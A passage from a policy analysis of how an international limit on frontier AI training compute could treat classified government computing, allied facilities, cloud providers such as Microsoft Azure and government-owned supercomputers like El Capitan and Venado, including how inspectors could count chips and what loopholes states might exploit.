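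Two allies could also split a training run. Suppose an American agency trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sent the weights to the Australian agency, which added another 6 × 10^25. On 20,000 chips, each half would take about 87 days. The finished model would be over the limit, but neither agency would have exceeded it alone. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to all the computing used to train a model, whichever state did it, and both allies would have to keep records that inspectors could compare.

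### Facilities on another state's soil

If the same hall were inside an American military base in Australia, it would be on Australian territory but under American control. The chemical treaty has rules for such places. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* calls the state that provides the territory the "Host State".

The state that owns the facility has the rights and duties of the inspected party, so the United States would decide what to cover under managed access. Australia would have to let the inspectors into the country, help them reach the base and support their work. According to the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, both governments would get notice at the same time, and both would have to accept the inspectors in advance. If either government had already rejected every Chinese inspector, the other could not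 admit one to the base.

The treaty's rule on abandoned chemical weapons would be a useful model for declarations. The state that left the weapons behind and the state where they lie are each fully responsible for ensuring that they are destroyed, even if the other does nothing. If both governments had the same duty to declare the chips in the base, neither could excuse an omission by blaming the other.

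NATO's system is harder to assign to a state. Google says the data will stay within "NATO's sovereign territory", but the alliance has no territory of its own, so the machines must be in a member country, which the announcement doesn't name. The 2001 articles leave open how far international organisations, and states acting through them, are responsible. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) covers that separately. If a NATO agency trained a forbidden model, the country with the machines could say it had only provided a building, and the other members could say the agency had acted on its own. Negotiators could avoid much of this dispute by making the host country declare every chip on its territory, including NATO's.

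### When only one ally joins

If Australia joined the agreement and the United States didn't, Australia would still have to declare the chips in the hall that the subsidiary runs and admit inspectors there. But Washington would have no duty to open the American base. Under the chemical treaty, a member in Australia's position must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in and, if it fails, show that it took them. China would then have proof that Australia had tried, but still wouldn't know how many chips were at the base.

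The Australian agency could also rent chips in the United States. The treaty has a similar rule for a member's facilities in a non-member's territory, but a rented cloud service might not count as an Australian facility. If it didn't, a limit that applied only to places would miss the training, while a limit on what a state's agencies do anywhere would still cover it.

The larger gap would appear if the United States joined and Australia didn't. The American company could send 100,000 chips to its Australian subsidiary, and an Australian agency could train a model there without breaking any promise, then give the weights to an American agency. Article 16 wouldn't apply, because Australia would have done nothing unlawful. It wouldn't apply if only Australia had joined either, because the training would not have been unlawful for the United States.

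| Who has joined | Who declares the subsidiary's hall | Who admits inspectors | Who is in breach after a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Australia | Australia | Australia, and the United States if it knowingly helped |
| Australia only | Australia | Australia | Australia |
| United States only | Nobody, unless the agreement covers exports or foreign subsidiaries | Nobody | Nobody, unless the agreement bans help to non-members and the United States gave it |

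China would probably insist that America's closest allies join too, or that the agreement restrict the export of chips and models to non-members. That restriction would be easier to enforce for chips than for models, because a model's weights can be carried on a drive in a diplomatic bag.

### What Microsoft could see and stop

Making the United States responsible for its companies' foreign customers would be more reasonable if the companies could detect a violation and stop it. The best public evidence on whether they can comes from Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, but it concerns Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, and not an air-gapped region.

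On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a "customised and segregated area" of Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that, according to leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to the unit.

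Microsoft (2025) had said in May that a review based on documents and interviews with dozens of employees had found no breach of its terms. After the article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Investigators used Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence of the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the article. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

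So a provider can learn something about how much a foreign military uses its cloud, and cut off the service, without reading any secrets. Such records, like the billing logs of a secret region, could also show a very large training run. But Microsoft acted only after journalists told it where to look, and Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company could not get.

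Cutting off the service didn't remove the data from the unit's control either. The unit appeared to have moved the data out of the country after the article came out, and sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. A military that lost access during a training run could take its half-trained model to another provider, unless the providers warned each other.

Microsoft's headquarters may also have known less than its local staff. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the company investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026, and Microsoft France took over the subsidiary's management. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the factual findings unchanged but promised to review how it oversees security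 clearances abroad. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the changes will affect employees with clearances from foreign governments. The staff of an allied top-secret cloud presumably need such clearances, and the ally's law may forbid them to tell an American manager what they see.

A provider would have less power over an air-gapped system. Microsoft says it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, and Google couldn't remotely switch off a German system to which it has no connection, though it could stop supplying updates. German critics fear that Washington might force a cut-off, and they point out that Microsoft reportedly blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after American sanctions. Google and BWI reject these concerns, according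 to heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*. Contracts can also protect the customer. Amazon's and Google's agreements with Israel are believed to be hard for the companies to cancel unilaterally, Globes reports.

The Azure case also shows a weakness in assigning responsibility by territory. An Israeli unit was using an American company's machines in the Netherlands. Under a territorial rule, the Dutch government would have to account for any AI chips there, though it might not know that a foreign military was using them. It could account for them properly only if cloud companies had to tell it which foreign governments were their customers.

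### Allied chips under the three views

An exemption for classified computing would have to specify whose computing it covers. If every member could exempt its own, China would face several secret clouds of unknown size, all supplied by the same few American companies. Supporters would point out that the allies' projects are probably small beside Amazon's American plans, judging by the sums published so far, but a supplier could add chips later.

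Declared sites suit allied clouds better. The host country can declare the chips and the exporting country can confirm the number, so a false declaration would require both governments to report the same false figure. But the agreement would need a joint cap on exempt chips. If the United States, Britain and Australia could each exempt 20,000, their combined 60,000 would be enough for three separate runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 145 days.

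Verifying what the chips compute would be harder than in the United States, because two governments might have secrets on the same machines and either could refuse to reveal them. But allied use is easier to discover, because more people in more countries know what the machines are doing. The use of Azure became public because some of those people talked to journalists.

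## Whether government-owned sites would make separation easier

Classified computing is hard to separate from commercial computing when cloud companies run it, because they also own commercial chips. A state could avoid this problem by doing its exempt AI work only on machines it owns. The United States already owns some very large machines, mainly at the laboratories that maintain its nuclear weapons.

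Government ownership would help most with the record of chip sales. In the earlier example, the hypothetical company could attribute 20,000 missing chips to classified work. If the government had bought those chips, the manufacturer's records would show only 100,000 sold to the company. The company could not attribute a shortfall to exempt chips, so inspectors could complete the commercial count even if the government kept its total secret.

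### What the government owns

The largest machine is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It cost $600 million and helps maintain nuclear weapons without underground tests, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Its work is classified, but much about its hardware is public. *Highlights* (2026), from the supercomputer ranking group TOP500, lists 11,340,000 cores. Each of the machine's AMD chips has 24 ordinary processor cores and 228 graphics units, which the list also counts as cores, so the machine has 45,000 chips. It draws 29.69 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest* gives its floor area as about 5,900 square feet (550 square metres).

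TOP500 lists El Capitan's speed as 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second, measured in the 64-bit arithmetic that physicists need. Developers train AI with shorter, less precise numbers that chips process much faster, so this speed isn't comparable with the FLOP figures used so far. On paper, each of El Capitan's chips is about as fast as an H100 at AI training arithmetic. At the rate used earlier, the machine would do 1.8 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 64 days, if Livermore stopped all its other work on it.

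Venado, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, is much smaller. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) and would need about three years for the same run. But it already runs a frontier developer's model. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in January 2025 to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models there for several national laboratories. By August the machine had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory planned to use Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

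An OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. A delivery like this should be easy to document, but someone could carry a model out in a briefcase just as easily.

Los Alamos has since ordered two more large systems, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (NNSA (2026)). Los Alamos National Laboratory says Mission will do only classified work, while HPE describes Vision as a machine for unclassified research. The systems will be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, according to the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

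Starlight, the first part of Mission, is due in late 2026. It will have two racks of 72 Rubin chips each, or 144 chips in total. The laboratory expects each chip to have more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's, so the two racks could match about 1,700 of Venado's 2,560 chips. The gain for training is likely to be smaller, because that comparison probably uses very low-precision arithmetic, which suits running a model better than training one.

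The Pentagon's own supercomputing centres, which belong to the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP), appear to have few AI chips. One Air Force system that HPCMP expected to enter service in 2026 has 40,960 processor cores but only 16 H100s. Those H100s would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The whole programme had about 120 petaflops of computing power after a purchase from its 2022 budget, according to HPCMP's *New HPC Systems at the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center*. That is a fifteenth of El Capitan's listed speed, though the 120-petaflop figure is old.

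The programme's equipment budget is small as well. The Pentagon requested $76.3 million for it in fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *High Perf Computing Mod Pgm (HPCMP)*. The Missile Defense Agency's single cloud order with Amazon is worth about twice as much per year.

### Easier to count

| What a verifier needs | Government-owned machines | Commercial classified regions |
|---|---|---|
| A known, fixed site | Public for the largest American machines | The customer agencies have the addresses |
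| A stable number of chips | Large orders, years apart | The company can add or replace chips at any time |
| One owner | Usually the government | A company that also owns commercial chips |
| Slow change of use | Moving a machine to another network takes planning, but changing its task takes minutes | Changing a task takes minutes |
| Experience with foreign inspectors | Some at weapons sites | No comparable history |

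Slow purchasing gives a rival time to react. Los Alamos unveiled Mission and Vision in autumn 2025, about two years before the first is due. Amazon, by contrast, says it can set up a contractor's classified environment in days.

However, Venado shows the risk of relying on public information. It opened in April 2024 for unclassified science, and its managers had always planned to move it to a secure network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). The laboratory said the move was under way in May 2025, whereas Keating dates it to August. Under an agreement with an exemption, the move would have exempted 2,560 monitored chips, and a rival reading these accounts couldn't have dated the change to within three months. The parties would need a rule requiring states to report such moves in advance.

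Some government machines aren't public either. HPCMP mentions "other restricted-access systems" at the same Air Force laboratory without describing them. Government ownership makes a chip count more stable, but the government still has to declare the count.

The American armed forces also hosted foreign inspectors at missile sites under START I, and that experience would carry over fairly well to counting racks.

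### Harder to check for training

At a nuclear laboratory, two of the more promising ways to detect training without reading secret data would probably work badly. One is limiting the speed of the links between chips. Weapons simulations need fast links too, because each chip models part of the problem and keeps exchanging results with the others. The limit would prevent El Capitan from doing much of what Livermore built it to do.

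The other method, which Kimpson and colleagues tested, uses a power meter to look for the regular rhythm of training. A large physics simulation can have a similar rhythm, so the meter might raise false alarms, or a state might blame a real alarm on a simulation. A commercial region that only runs finished models would be easier to check by both methods.

The Atomic Energy Act would also make it harder for inspectors to rerun any of the work, because they would need nuclear weapons data.

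A government could avoid much of this by running AI and physics simulations on different machines. The chip market may encourage this separation. Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on nuclear weapons, is worried about finding chips for high-precision simulations because the large manufacturers now design mainly for AI, according to Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026). Sandia is testing chips from the Israeli startup NextSilicon as an alternative. If such chips proved too slow to train large models, an agreement could cover only the AI machines.

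### Whether these machines could carry the demand

Venado is probably large enough for the laboratories' ordinary questions. OpenAI planned to give about 15,000 scientists access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. With a model of the size assumed earlier, Venado could process at most about 220 billion tokens a day. At a tenth of that rate, each scientist would get 1.5 million tokens a day, or roughly a million words.

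However, AI agents that work on their own and programs that search millions of intercepted messages can use far more tokens than people typing questions, and use them faster than anyone could read them. Los Alamos's Gary Grider told Keating that demand for the new model was immediately overwhelming. Venado also has to run simulations.

The gap is much wider for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The 96 commercial sites that Epoch AI tracks have the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, including 2.12 million at the two largest, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). El Capitan equals 0.3 percent of the 96-site total, based on the rough comparison with the H100.

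| Machine or site | AI chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| New Air Force system | 16 H100s | About 500 years |
| Venado | 2,560 | 3 years |
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 64 days |
| Planned federal "AI factories" at Amazon | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Average of the two largest commercial sites | 1.06 million H100-equivalents | 3 days |

El Capitan and the Energy Department's two other machines of its class, Frontier and Aurora, together draw 93 megawatts, about 7 percent of the 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon plans to add for the government. These machines could not replace the planned commercial regions, even if all their scientific work stopped.

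The government could buy more chips, and money might not be the main obstacle. The El Capitan supercomputer cost about $13,000 a chip. At three times that price, 100,000 chips would cost about $4 billion, less than a seventh of the $29.5 billion the Pentagon has requested for AI computing in 2027. Finding enough chips to buy would be harder than paying for them. The TOP500 list of November 2026 had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and ITPro attributes this to AI companies taking the best hardware.

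Agencies are meanwhile moving toward commercial clouds. NNSA, which oversees El Capitan and Venado, has opened a secret cloud with Amazon. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a plan to run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for compartmented intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). An agreement that allowed exempt work only on government machines would have to reverse this trend.

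### Ownership blurs too

Government employees rarely run the machines at government-owned sites. A private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for NNSA. ITPro's *BAE Systems lands $699 million US army HPC contract* reported that BAE Systems, a British defence company, won a $699 million contract to operate and maintain the Pentagon's supercomputing centres until 2027. Sandia's supercomputers stand on an Air Force base, although the laboratory works for the Energy Department.

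None of this has to be a major problem for a verifier, because the government still owns the chips and can declare them. As a compromise, the Pentagon could buy the chips and pay Amazon to run them at a separate site. It would still have the company's expertise, and the chips would be out of Amazon's commercial accounts. The Pentagon would lose some of the flexibility of renting, because it would have to pay for idle chips and replace old ones.

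Shared use is a bigger problem. Lux, a new machine at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory, has more than 4,000 AMD chips and came from a $1 billion deal between the department and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). About half of its time is for the Genesis Mission and the rest is available to AMD, as The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports. If training ran at 40 percent of Lux's peak speed, AMD could reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months using only its half of the time. An agreement that exempted everything at a government laboratory would also exempt AMD's commercial work on Lux.

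Land ownership would not reliably separate government chips from commercial ones either. If a company built a commercial data centre on a military base or beside a nuclear laboratory, its chips would be on government property but would still be commercial. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that colocating frontier AI development with nuclear work creates "grey zones", where a hacker after a company's models might also pick up nuclear information. An inspector's request to see the company's chips could likewise look like an attempt to spy on the laboratory. When choosing land, the government could prevent this by following Scher and Thiergart's advice to keep AI data centres off sensitive military sites.

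Networks can also join government and commercial machines. The Pentagon has hired Parallel Works to give military researchers one interface for its own computing centres and secure commercial clouds, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Parallel Works Wins DoD Contract for HPC Modernization*. If a similar system linked classified sites, a record of the government's own chips would miss the work the government sent to commercial machines. A workable exemption would therefore have to require that the government owned the chips and that only exempt work ran on them. It would also have to cover rented chips separately.

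### A rule that also works for China

Government ownership would be a poor test in China, because the state also owns commercial companies such as China Telecom, which sells cloud services to the public. If an agreement exempted all state-owned computing, Beijing could leave a large part of its commercial cloud unmonitored. The agreement would have to name the bodies whose computers are exempt, such as the armed forces and particular ministries, and apply the same list of functions to both countries.

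Chinese government machines are also less visible than American ones. TOP500 depends on owners to submit their systems, and China had 18 on the November 2026 list, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). A year earlier, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several machines of El Capitan's class but no longer took part in the ranking. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place in June 2026, but a rival can't tell from that entry how many other machines exist.

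LineShine also raises a problem of definition. It uses no AI accelerators, only 45,360 ordinary processors (13,789,440 cores at 304 each), so an agreement that counted "AI chips" might count none. But these processors run about 3.6 times as fast with less precise numbers, according to Tom's Hardware, which would make the whole machine capable of about 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed it would reach 10^26 FLOP in 146 days. Training would probably run well below the benchmark speed, but even at half that speed it would take less than ten months. Negotiators would therefore have to define exempt computing by a machine's capability rather than its maker's label for the chips.

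The public description of LineShine covers its builder, processors and speed, none of which is evidence for or against military use. Claims about Chinese companies need similar care. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which runs one of China's largest commercial clouds, to its list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Tencent called this a mistake and said it was not a military supplier. Even if the listing is right, it doesn't show that the Chinese armed forces run AI on Tencent's machines.

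If Chinese agencies use commercial clouds, a rule that limited exempt work to government-owned sites would force China, like the United States, to either move the work or let inspectors monitor it. If they already use mostly their own machines, American negotiators would be offering to restructure the Pentagon's cloud business in return for a promise that required much less change from China.

### What ownership adds to each proposal

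A complete exemption would be much better if it covered only government-owned chips. Companies could no longer blame missing chips on classified work, and a government that wanted a bigger exemption would have to buy the chips itself. But nothing would limit how many it bought, and a machine like El Capitan could already complete a forbidden run in about two months. The Pentagon would also have to buy its share of Amazon's classified chips or accept monitoring of them, which supporters of this view want to avoid.

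The proposal for declared, separate computing fits government sites best, because the United States has already published much of what it would declare about its largest machines. But it could also keep using commercial regions. A cloud company could buy its classified chips through a separate account, and the government could declare that account's total, which would help inspectors about as much as government ownership. This would be cheaper than moving the machines but would require more trust in the company's records.

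Government ownership would do less to help inspectors verify what classified chips compute, and the nuclear laboratories would be among the worst places to start. A new government-owned site that only ran finished models would be better. It would hold no weapons simulations, so the government could accept slow links between groups of chips and a power meter outside the fence.
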